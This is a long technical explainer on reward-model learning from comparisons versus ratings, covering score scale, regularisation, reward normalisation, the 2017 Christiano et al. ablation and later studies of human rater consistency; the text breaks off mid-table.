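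The growth slows because the corrections shrink. If training adjusts a single score difference by plain gradient descent, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the difference reaches about 4.6 after a thousand steps and 11.5 after a million. Adam can make the difference grow faster because it enlarges the steps when recent gradients have been small.

Glickman cites a 1957 condition for the best-fitting scores to be finite when each item has its own score. Every group of items must have at least one win and one loss against items outside the group. An error-free judge's labels don't meet this condition, because the best clip never loses.

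*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves a similar result for reward models that learn from graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These models learn both the scores and the thresholds between grades. If a model can put every training example between the right thresholds, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit unless the designer adds regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values.

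In practice, several things keep the scores finite:

- **Imperfect fit.** If the model ranks some pairs wrongly, larger scores make its loss on those pairs worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, saw such errors in the racing game Enduro. Points there depend on the car's speed, so their error-free program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model could not reproduce these choices, and its loss stayed more than four times as high as the lowest possible value. To the model, such labels are much like noise.
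- **Regularisation.** Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues also penalised the square of the predicted rewards, which limits their scale directly.
- **Short training.** Lambert reports that reward models for language usually see their training data only once, to avoid overfitting. This also gives the scores less time to grow.

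The strength of the regularisation affects the final scale. One of Glickman's methods adds a fraction of a win to each side's results. If the fraction is a half, the player who won all five games has 5.5 wins against 0.5, which gives a score gap of 2.4. If it is a twentieth, the gap is 4.6.

### The assumption that one answer in ten is random

Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas the logistic function predicts almost none when the gap is large. Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption and give the formula for the adjusted probability:

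adjusted P = 0.9·P + 0.05

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so this allows for 5 per cent of all answers being wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5 to 10 per cent of their human judges' labels were wrong.

The adjusted probability always lies between 5 and 95 per cent, so no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss. The derivative with respect to d is now at most about 0.63. It also falls towards 0 when a label contradicts a very confident prediction, so one obviously wrong label has little effect on training.

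It might seem that a cap on the probability would also cap the scores. In fact it makes them larger, because the model no longer has to keep its scores small to account for occasional mistakes. The table shows the score difference that fits best when judges see the same pair many times:

| Share of judges who prefer A | Best difference without the assumption | Best difference with it |
|---|---|---|
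| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.9 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.6 | no limit |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The assumption therefore affects the scale but isn't enough to determine it. If the judge makes no errors, something else still has to stop the scores from growing.

### How many pellets is a ghost worth?

A single comparison contains no more information about the size of a reward than a clipped reward does. But comparisons between clips of behavior can recover the relative sizes of rewards, because a clip can contain several events.

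Take the invented game in which a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost 200. Clipping turns both into 1. An error-free judge now compares a clip that contains one ghost with clips that contain different numbers of pellets:

| Pellets in the other clip | True totals | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 10 | Ghost |
| 19 | 200 and 190 | Ghost |
| 20 | 200 and 200 | Neither |
| 21 | 200 and 210 | Pellets |

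Let the reward model give g to a ghost, p to a pellet and 0 to everything else. To agree with the labels for 19 and 21 pellets, it needs

19·p < g < 21·p

The ghost must therefore be worth between 19 and 21 pellets, and the tie at 20 means it is worth exactly 20. A model that gave both events a reward of 1 would predict that two pellets beat a ghost, which contradicts the labels. The labels determine only the ratio, so g = 20 and p = 1 give the same ranking as g = 2 and p = 0.1.

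Comparisons can show how many pellets a ghost is worth only if that many pellets fit into a clip. An Atari clip lasted about 1.7 seconds. If the agent can eat at most five pellets in that time, the labeler always prefers the clip with the ghost, and the labels show only that a ghost is worth more than five pellets, not how much more.

An event of intermediate value can show how many pellets a ghost is worth. Suppose the game also has a fruit worth 50 points. One fruit ties with five pellets, and one ghost ties with four fruits, so a ghost is worth 20 pellets, even though no clip contains more than five events. Ibarz and colleagues describe the same limitation. Comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100, so to learn the difference, the model must see pairs of clips linked by an intermediate reward.

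Longer clips would hold more pellets but take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips was more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length, because people spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was going on.

Judges who make mistakes can supply information about size that an error-free judge can't. If their errors follow a logistic distribution with a spread of 40 points, they will prefer three pellets to two in 56 per cent of cases, which gives a pellet a score of 0.25. They will prefer a ghost to five pellets in 97.7 per cent of cases, which puts the ghost 3.75 above the five pellets. The ghost's score is therefore 5, or 20 times a pellet's. This method recovers the ratio from short clips, but it needs a great many labels and depends on the errors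 having the assumed distribution.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how well a reward model learned relative reward sizes by comparing the true and predicted rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps in nine Atari games. If the model had learned every relative size correctly, plotting one reward against the other would have given a straight line. With error-free labels, the two rewards generally agreed well, especially over the longer stretches.

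Seaquest was an exception. The player commands a submarine and can earn points by shooting enemies or bringing divers to the surface. The comparisons did not accurately capture how much more the divers were worth. The agent scored about 500, while a similar agent that learned from the true reward scored 12,400. The missing relative size can't account for all of the gap, because Ibarz and colleagues had also hidden the ends of games from their agent and replaced them with a small penalty, so it could gain more by staying underwater and shooting until it ran out of air.

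### Scale matters again when the agent learns

Comparisons made by a human or an error-free judge do not depend on the unit of the true reward. But the agent learns from a reward model's scores, and their scale depends on the judges' consistency, the regularisation and the length of training. Two reward models that rank everything in the same order can therefore differ widely in scale.

This is harmless for some uses. For example, a program can write several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for choosing good responses needs only to rank them correctly. Multiplying every score by 3 would not change which response the program keeps.

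Reinforcement learning is different because it weighs the scores against other quantities. In language-model training, one of these is usually a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. If β is the weight of the penalty, π₀ the starting model and R the score, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

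Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying R by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The entropy bonus behaves in the same way. Suppose that the starting model gives two responses equal probability, that their scores differ by 1 and that β is 0.5:

| Scores multiplied by | Best probability of the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 98% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the best policy is not.

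Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for robotics or 0.05 for Atari. The smaller figure is about the spread of clipped rewards in a game where the agent scores once every 400 steps. It let them keep the settings they used for training on the real rewards. They also trained several reward models and normalised each one before averaging them. Otherwise, the model with the largest scores would have dominated the average.

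The reward model keeps learning while the agent trains, so the scale of its rewards can drift. Ibarz and colleagues therefore repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps, using all the clips labelled by then. They chose the standard deviation of 0.05 by experiment and called it important for stable training, because deep reinforcement learning is "very sensitive to the reward scale". With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose reward was always one standard deviation above the mean would have a return of 5, so the value function did not have to predict very large numbers.

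Their agent learned partly from stored experience and recalculated the rewards with the current reward model each time it used that experience. This kept old and new rewards on the same scale. They hoped that having the agent predict a distribution of returns would make it less sensitive to scale, but could not get this training to work reliably.

Like Pop-Art, all these normalisations preserve the relative distances between rewards, so a ghost is still worth 20 pellets afterwards.

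### What language-model training does at this step

Recent language-model pipelines often normalise the advantages, either as well as or instead of the rewards. The version of PPO in TRL, a widely used open-source library, normalises them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL's developers consider this important. Normalising only the advantages protects the policy's updates from the reward scale, but the value function still has to predict returns in the reward model's units.

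*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) normalises rewards twice. Before training, the researchers ran the starting model on all the training prompts, recorded the mean and standard deviation of its rewards under each reward model, and used these fixed numbers to normalise later rewards. During training, the language model wrote four responses to each prompt. The researchers subtracted the mean reward of the four from each response's reward, then normalised the results over the whole batch.

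Normalising the rewards over the batch would cancel any constant factor in them if the KL penalty is applied separately. The fixed numbers would then have little effect on training, but they made different reward models comparable, which was the researchers' stated purpose.

GRPO has no value function, so when it is used with a reward model trained on comparisons, no network has to predict the size of a reward or return by regression. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting the mean in GRPO's normalisation fixes the zero point, which comparisons do not determine, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective temperature, which is the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

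Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation can greatly change the effective penalty weight. If the weight is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 2, the balance between reward and penalty is the same as with the original rewards and a weight of 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the equivalent weight is only 0.002. Relative to the original scores, the penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the reward model gives the responses similar scores.

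Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies differences that may be meaningless. Four responses with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that leaving out the division made training more stable and effective when most responses to a prompt earned nearly the same reward, as with easy questions. When rewards varied more, training was generally stable with or without the division.

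## What did the 2017 experiment find, and was scale the reason?

If a judge makes no errors, their comparisons do not depend on the unit of reward, so a reward model that learns from them avoids at least one difficulty of regression. Christiano and colleagues tested whether such a model also trains better agents. The test was part of an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. In the version they called "target", they replaced comparisons with numerical scores.

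### Scores and comparisons from one oracle

Both kinds of label came from an error-free program, or oracle. In the standard version, the oracle compared two clips. In the target version, it reported a clip's true total reward R, and the reward model learned to match it by minimising the squared error:

loss = (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₖ - R)²

The agent learned from the reward model's predictions in both versions, and the researchers measured how much true reward it collected. No human judges took part, so the result does not depend on which kind of label people find easier to give.

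The robotics tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included walking, hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum. Each version received 700 labels, and each learning curve averages five runs. In Atari, each version received about 5,500 labels, with rewards clipped to between -1 and +1. Those curves average three runs, except for the target version of BeamRider, which had two.

On the eight robotics tasks, the comparison version nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward with 700 oracle labels, and slightly outperformed it with 1,400. In Atari, it came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels, but never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout.

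Comparisons clearly worked better in robotics, but neither kind of label was consistently better in Atari. Christiano and colleagues called the differences in Atari significant, but they published learning curves without a table of final scores or a statistical test, so they probably meant that the differences were large.

In 2024, the research group VITALab published a summary of Christiano and colleagues' paper that describes the curves differently, with comparisons doing better in every game except Breakout. If that is right, comparisons kept their advantage in most games even after clipping removed differences in scale. The paper's own description deserves more weight, because Christiano and colleagues had the data behind the curves. With only three runs per game, one curve can also lie above another by chance.

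### The case for scale

The explanation that Christiano and colleagues offered, that varying reward scale complicates regression, fits the results in two ways.

Regression did worse than comparisons in robotics, although its labels contained more information. Knowing which of two clips has the higher total isn't enough to recover the totals, whereas if each score covered one clip, 700 scores would determine the winner in all 244,650 possible pairs. The scores were also free of errors, and the true rewards were simple functions of the robot's observations (second-degree polynomials). So the problem seems to have been fitting the scores.

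The paper does not specify whether a score label covered one clip or both clips of a pair, which weakens this argument a little. If it covered one, the comparison version was trained on 1,400 clips, a wider sample of behaviour than the target version's 700.

The Atari results also fit the scale explanation. Clipping kept the totals small in every game, and regression no longer lost consistently. But scores also carry information that comparisons lack. When two clips both contain no rewards, as was fairly common in games with rare rewards, the oracle can only report a tie. It would report the same tie if both clips contained one reward, but the scores would change from 0 to 1. If scale had been regression's only handicap, this extra information might have given it the lead. Either the information was worth little or regression had another handicap that clipping did not remove.

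Reward scale could have varied in the robotics tasks for several reasons. Clips had more steps in some tasks than in others, so a reward of 1 per step could total 15 in one task and 60 in another. Totals can also grow as a robot learns. A quarter of the labels came from an untrained policy at the start, and a robot that moves at random covers much less ground than one that has learned to run. The researchers had also changed the tasks so that a fall brought a penalty instead of ending the episode, which may have produced some very low totals. They did not say which kind of variation they meant.

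### What else could explain the result

Each robotics task had its own reward model, so a task with large rewards could not dominate the training of a shared network. Differences in reward scale between tasks could matter only through shared settings, such as the step size. How much they mattered would depend on the optimiser, which the paper does not name for the reward model. With Adam, the effect might have been small, as it was when Schaul and colleagues trained a separate network for each Atari game.

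The difference between the robotics and Atari results is also hard to attribute to clipping alone, because the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, the robotics agent learned with TRPO, which limits how far the policy can change in one update, and the Atari agent learned with A2C.

| | Robotics | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 700 | About 5,500 |
| True reward | Based on distances, positions and velocities | Clipped changes in the game score |
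| Input to the reward model | The robot's observations and actions | Four screen images |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Agent's algorithm | TRPO | A2C |

Any of these could affect how well regression does against comparisons. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so older clips dropped out and growth in the totals over training would have caused less trouble even without reward clipping.

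The rest of the system may have suited comparisons better than scores. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips for which their reward models disagreed about which clip was better. Those pairs are useful to compare, but the most useful clips to score may be ones whose totals the models disagree about. Two models can predict very different totals for a clip and still agree that it is better than another. Christiano and colleagues also mention no separate tuning for the target version.

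Regression also has to learn the overall level of the rewards, which the agent does not need. Suppose a model's prediction for every 30-step clip is 60 points too high, or 2 points per step. Its squared error is 3,600 on every clip, so training makes large changes to correct it. But normalising the predicted rewards before the agent learned from them would have removed the extra 2 points anyway, and they cancel in comparisons of equally long clips. Regression would have this disadvantage even if the spread of rewards were the same in every task.

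Finally, the experiment measured the agents' performance, which is only indirect evidence about the regression. If scale made the scores hard to fit, the reward model should have made larger errors on new clips or ranked them in the wrong order. The paper reports neither the errors nor the ranking accuracy for the target version.

### An experiment that could tell

The ablation has no version with normalised scores. Such a version would have kept the tasks, the agents and the squared error the same while changing the scale of the targets. Different ways of rescaling would also separate the possible causes:

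| Change to the scores before regression | Likely cause if regression then caught up |
|---|---|
| Divide by one constant per task | The task's typical reward size did not suit the shared settings |
| Subtract a running mean and divide by a running spread | The level of the totals, or their growth during training |
| Replace each total with its rank among all labelled clips | Extreme or uneven totals within a task |

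The last version is necessary because normalisation preserves relative distances. If most clips have totals near 1 and one has a total of 1,000, that clip is still an extreme outlier after normalisation and dominates the squared error. With ranks, it is only one place above the next clip. If regression still did worse with ranks, the cause would probably be something other than scale, such as the choice of clips.

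An even simpler test would be to multiply the true rewards by 0.01, 1 and 100 and run both versions at each scale. The oracle's comparisons would stay the same, so any change in the comparison version's results would be due to chance. If the target version did well at one multiplier and badly at another, units would explain at least part of its failure, but if it lost by the same margin every time, units could not be the reason.

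Atari would allow the opposite test, in which the oracle uses unclipped rewards for both kinds of label. If scale is the explanation, regression should fall furthest behind comparisons in games with large and uneven scores. The gap should not change in Pong, where clipping has no effect.

### Regression on raw totals can work

The 2017 result does not show that regression on totals always fails in robotics. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) used it successfully on MuJoCo tasks in which the agent receives no reward until the end of an episode and then receives the total. A reward model learns to spread this total over the individual steps. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (2024), which later applied the method to conversation, gives its loss for one random sample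 of steps as

loss = (R - (T/K) · (sum of r̂ over K randomly chosen steps))²

where T is the length of the episode. In the MuJoCo experiments, T was 1,000 and K was 64, so the model added up its predictions for 64 steps and multiplied the sum by about 15.6. Agents that learned from these predicted rewards generally outperformed agents trained with the rival methods.

This is the same kind of loss that did badly in 2017 on the same family of tasks, but the data here were far more plentiful because every episode came with its total. None of the rival methods learned from comparisons. Squared error on totals is therefore probably workable in robotics, but comparisons might still be better when labels are scarce.

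### Ten-point ratings against comparisons

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained agents on six kinds of simulated labels in ten environments: six MuJoCo tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Two of the kinds were comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, which a program generated from the true reward using the same collection of 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons and squared error for ratings.

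To produce the ratings, the researchers divided each environment's range of clip returns into ten equal-width bins. Returns between 0 and 5 and returns between 0 and 5,000 would both become ratings from 1 to 10. Binning removes most of the scale problem before the regression begins, so this experiment is closer to the missing version with normalised scores than to a repeat of the 2017 experiment.

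Bins of equal width can lose a lot of detail, though. If one clip has a return of 1,000 and all the others are below 100, the bins are about 100 points wide and all the other clips get a rating of 1. The outlier can no longer disrupt the regression, but the ratings don't distinguish a return of 5 from one of 95, as a comparison would.

With error-free labels, Metz and colleagues found that other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments, and they questioned the assumption that comparisons are superior. They did not report that either ratings or comparisons were consistently better. In the MuJoCo tasks, reward models trained on either type of label produced rewards that correlated highly with the true reward.

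The researchers then added random errors to the underlying returns. These errors could move a rating up or down the scale, and they reversed a comparison if they changed which clip had the higher return. Both kinds of reward model lost accuracy as the errors grew, and they lost more than some of the other kinds did. The agents were often less affected than the reward models.

The amount of data made a clearer difference. When Metz and colleagues trained on fewer labels, results from ratings got noticeably worse, while results from comparisons held up relatively well. They cautioned that they had computed the bins from the full set of clips, so the smaller sets did not quite match what a researcher with few labels would have. Still, 700 labels is a small number, so comparisons may have won in 2017 partly because labels were scarce. With so few labels, comparisons might do better even when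 scale is not a problem.

Several details make the contest between ratings and comparisons less even than the shared clips suggest:

- The researchers discarded pairs whose returns were very close, so the comparisons left out the hardest cases.
- They averaged the predictions of several related reward models. In a preliminary test on one task, this kind of averaging had greatly improved the agent trained on comparisons but made the agent trained on ratings worse.
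- They normalised the learned rewards for agents trained with PPO but not for those trained with Soft Actor-Critic. Differences in the scale of the learned rewards could therefore affect the second group, although automatic adjustment of the entropy weight should have reduced the effect.

The rating scale could also cause trouble because it starts at 1. The predicted rewards in a clip have to add up to its rating, so a 50-step clip rated 10 needs an average reward of 0.2 per step. If a robot falls over after five steps and gets a rating of 1, those five steps also need an average of 0.2. This pushes the model towards rewarding the moments before a fall as highly as expert movement. A scale that started at 0 would avoid this, so any harm caused by starting at 1 would be little evidence against regression in general.

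The same study also tested two types of label that are closer to those in the 2017 experiment because they don't use bins. Metz and colleagues grouped similar moments of behaviour into 10,000 clusters. In one version, the reward model learned the average true reward of each cluster with squared error. In the other, it learned from comparisons between clusters. These two versions generally gave the best results of the six, so regression on unbinned rewards was among the most successful methods in an experiment that included MuJoCo tasks. This doesn't contradict the 2017 finding, because averages for single steps vary less than totals for whole clips, and 10,000 labels is a lot. But it is evidence against the idea that reward scale generally makes regression fail in robotics.

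The study also shows that an agent's performance is a poor guide to how well its reward model fits. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true ones, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower, but the agents did nearly as well as experts. Also unlike in the 2017 experiment, the labels did not change while the agent trained. If regression failed in 2017 because reward totals grew as the robots improved, this experiment could not have reproduced the problem.

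### Ratings as categories

A reward model can also learn from ratings without regression. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treated each rating as a category, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and trained the model to predict the category of a clip. They first converted the clip's predicted return to a number between 0 and 1:

(predicted return - lowest predicted return) / (highest predicted return - lowest predicted return)

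Each clip's predicted reward is rescaled to a number from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values among the labelled clips. Multiplying all the predicted rewards by 1,000 does not change this number. Each category covers part of the range, and the model gives the highest probability to the category whose part contains the number. The researchers set the boundaries so that each category contained as many predictions as there were ratings in that category.

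The researchers tested the method with simulated ratings on two tasks, using ten runs per setting, and compared it with an established method that learns from comparisons. Each method received 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. Both collected labels where several reward models disagreed most, a rule the researchers adapted to ratings. Using this rule for both methods avoids one possible unfairness of the 2017 experiment.

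The results depended on the number of categories. In Walker, more categories were better, and ratings with five or six categories did better than comparisons. In Quadruped, ratings with two or three categories did better than comparisons, but adding more made them worse. White and colleagues suspected the cause was how they had generated the ratings, by dividing the largest possible range of clip rewards into equal parts. They report no single number of categories that did better than comparisons in both tasks, so a researcher who chose the wrong number in advance could have missed the advantage of ratings.

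### Squared error on ranks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, returned to squared error but applied it to ranks. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating category, adds up the predicted rewards of each clip (with later ones discounted) and ranks the clips by the result. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. Here is an example with three clips:

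| Rating | Predicted return | Rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad) | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (neutral) | 900 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (good) | 35 | 0 | 4 |

The loss is 6/3, or 2. Multiplying every predicted return by ten would leave the ranks and the loss unchanged. Exact ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent can't use them. R4 therefore trains on a smooth approximation, which usually comes close to the exact ranks at suitable settings.

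R4 also lets the categories change during training. At first, when nearly all behaviour is bad, it splits bad behaviour into fine categories. Once better clips appear, it merges those categories into one and adds new ones at the top. This deals with returns that grow as the agent improves, which fixed bins of equal width handle badly.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with simulated ratings on six control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per task. They compared it with White and colleagues' category method and with three methods that learn from comparisons. Every method received the same number of labels, although a comparison covers two clips and a rating covers only one. R4 matched or beat all four other methods on every task. It learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four.

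R4 also selected its clips differently and collected more of its labels early in training, so its lead over methods that learn from comparisons might not come from the ratings or the loss. Kharyal and colleagues partly tested this. Giving the rival methods the same label schedule made them worse. Removing both the schedule and the clip selection from R4 made little difference on two of the three tasks tested.

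A separate experiment isolated the effect of the loss on three other tasks, where R4 and the category method learned from the same fixed set of rated clips. R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns on all three. Since R4 uses squared error, this suggests that squared error is not a problem in itself when the targets are small whole numbers. But the experiment had no comparison labels or raw totals, so it can't show how much of the 2017 gap was due to scale.

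## Which works better when people give the labels?

The 2017 experiment tested regression against comparisons using error-free labels from a program, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks and for new behaviours such as backflips. They reported this as an observation from their own work and gave no measured rate of agreement.

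In the robotics tasks, people's comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In Atari, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggested several reasons why human labels were less effective, including mistakes and inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same training run.

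### Each rater has a private scale

Suppose that Anna and Ben rate clips of a simulated robot from 1 to 10. They agree about which clips are better, but Anna is generous and Ben is strict:

| Clip | Anna's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stumbles | 6 | 2 |
| The robot walks | 8 | 3 |
| The robot runs | 10 | 4 |

If Anna rates only the stumbling clip and Ben only the running one, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score stumbling (6) above running (4). If both rate every clip, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their ratings. For the running clip that is 7, 3 points from each rating. More training can't remove this error unless the model's input identifies who gave each rating.

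Reward scale can differ between people, just as it does between games. A simple model of a rater's score for a clip of quality V is a + b·V, where a is the rater's generosity and b is how much of the scale they use. If stumbling, walking and running have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, Anna has a = 4 and b = 2, while Ben has a = 1 and b = 1. As long as b is positive, a and b don't affect which of two clips a person prefers, just as a change of unit doesn't, so Anna and Ben would give the same comparison labels.

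A designer could instead normalise each person's ratings to the same mean and spread, as multi-task Pop-Art did for each game. This works if everyone sees a similar mix of clips and each person's standards stay constant, but standards can drift. Someone who gave 8 to the first robot that walked may give 4 to the same walk after an hour of watching robots run. If the rater's standards rise as the agent improves, the ratings can stay flat, but a direct comparison of an old clip with a new one would still show the improvement.

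Comparisons don't settle disagreements about what is good. If Anna cares about speed and Ben about posture, their comparisons will conflict just as their ratings would.

### When does comparing beat scoring?

In 2005, Neil Stewart and colleagues argued that people place things on an absolute scale by making relative judgements. This gives reason to doubt that people compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If they don't, scores may be less useful than comparisons, even though anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher.

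Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, whom the researchers randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

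The later paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives revised figures for the same seven tasks:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time when comparing | Median time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
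| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising line | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The piano notes illustrate the limits of absolute judgement, since few people can name a note's frequency but many can hear which of two notes is higher.

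Comparing was also faster in every task, but this advantage may be smaller than it looks. The comparing group saw the items in pairs, so if each item appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many answers. That would account for most of the time saved.

The size of the difference in errors is also uncertain. In the 2014 version, people made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in all seven tasks, and the error rate for scoring city distances was 46 per cent instead of 20.

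A comparison still carries less information than a score, so fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better final estimates. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues used a model of comparison that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each item has a fixed quality V, and a person perceives the difference between two qualities with a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with spread σ, then

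P(A preferred) = Φ((V(A) - V(B)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. For scoring, they assumed that each score is the true quality plus a normal error with spread s.

They calculated the worst-case squared error of the best possible estimation method. With d items and a large number n of answers, this error is proportional to d/n for both scores and comparisons. Which works better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the qualities vary, but not on the number of items or answers.

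The theorem is less useful for finding the exact threshold, because its constants are loose. It guarantees an advantage for comparing only if s is at least nine times σ, and for scoring only if s is less than about a seventieth of σ, and nearly all practical cases fall between these bounds.

A rough calculation gives a sharper threshold when there are many items of nearly equal quality. For two such items, a comparison carries 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the information in a numerical measurement of their difference with the same noise. But each comparison tells us about two items, while each score tells us about one. The expected squared errors per item are then about

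scoring: s² · d/n

comparing: (π/4) · σ² · d/n

Comparing works better if σ, the error in a comparison, is less than about 1.13 times s, the error in a single score. If people compared by scoring both items and subtracting, the two errors would combine to make σ 1.41 times s, and scoring would work better. So comparing is better only when people can judge a difference more accurately by perceiving it directly than by scoring each item. The advantage also shrinks when items are far apart, because everyone then gives the same answer, which doesn't show how large the gap is.

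Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time and checked the final estimates on three tasks. For spelling mistakes, where scoring was only slightly noisier than comparing, the squared error was marginally lower with scores (0.350) than with comparisons (0.358). Comparisons had the lower error on the other two tasks, with 0.168 against 0.330 for city distances and 0.444 against 0.508 for piano notes. The 2015 paper repeats these estimates, but its revised error rates make the large gap for city distances harder to explain.

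They advised collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known values, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between them. Measuring the noise is harder for a reward model, because nobody knows the true quality of a backflip or an essay.

### The same responses, rated and compared

For language models, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. This work, mainly from Nvidia, built on HelpSteer2, a collection of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two responses on a form with seven options, marking one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marking neither as valid. The form had no option for a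 tie because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

Most pairs had labels from three to five people. The researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs for which even these three preferences differed widely, and then another 22 per cent whose average rounded to 0. For example, two votes for "Response 1 is slightly better" and one for "Response 2 is slightly better" average to about a third of a step, which rounds to 0, so the researchers dropped the pair.

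They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

| Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.791 |
| Preferences, before filtering | 0.489 |
| Preferences, without outliers and widely disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| Preferences, also without pairs that averaged 0 | 0.878 |

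Wang and colleagues point out that the final figure is higher than the one for ratings. This is weak evidence that people compare more consistently than they rate, because the last two steps removed the pairs that people disagreed about. The raw figure of 0.489, on the other hand, may understate how consistently people compare. Two annotators who think the responses are equally good can both give them a 3 and agree perfectly, but on the comparison form they have to choose one and may choose differently. The final HelpSteer2 ratings also had their outliers removed, so 0.489 is probably not the right figure to compare with 0.791 either.

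The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Part of this agreement may arise because annotators compared the two responses just after rating them.

In 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. On a scale with only five levels, two responses can both earn a 3 even if one is slightly better, and a comparison can detect the difference. Survey researchers similarly found in 2000 that forced rankings separated people's values more finely than ratings did.

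However, the instructions may have produced some of these preferences. Annotators had to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied, so three annotators who saw no difference in quality could all choose the same response and appear to share a real preference.

### Regression against Bradley-Terry on human labels

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting each time from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The regression model learned to predict ratings with squared error. The comparison models used three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. With d for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, σ now for the logistic function, and m for the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), these are

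plain: -ln σ(d)

margin: -ln σ(d - m)

weighted: -m · ln σ(d)

The plain loss ignores the strength. The margin loss asks for a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The weighted loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to d, which determines how strongly each pair changes the model:

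| Preference | Score difference d | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
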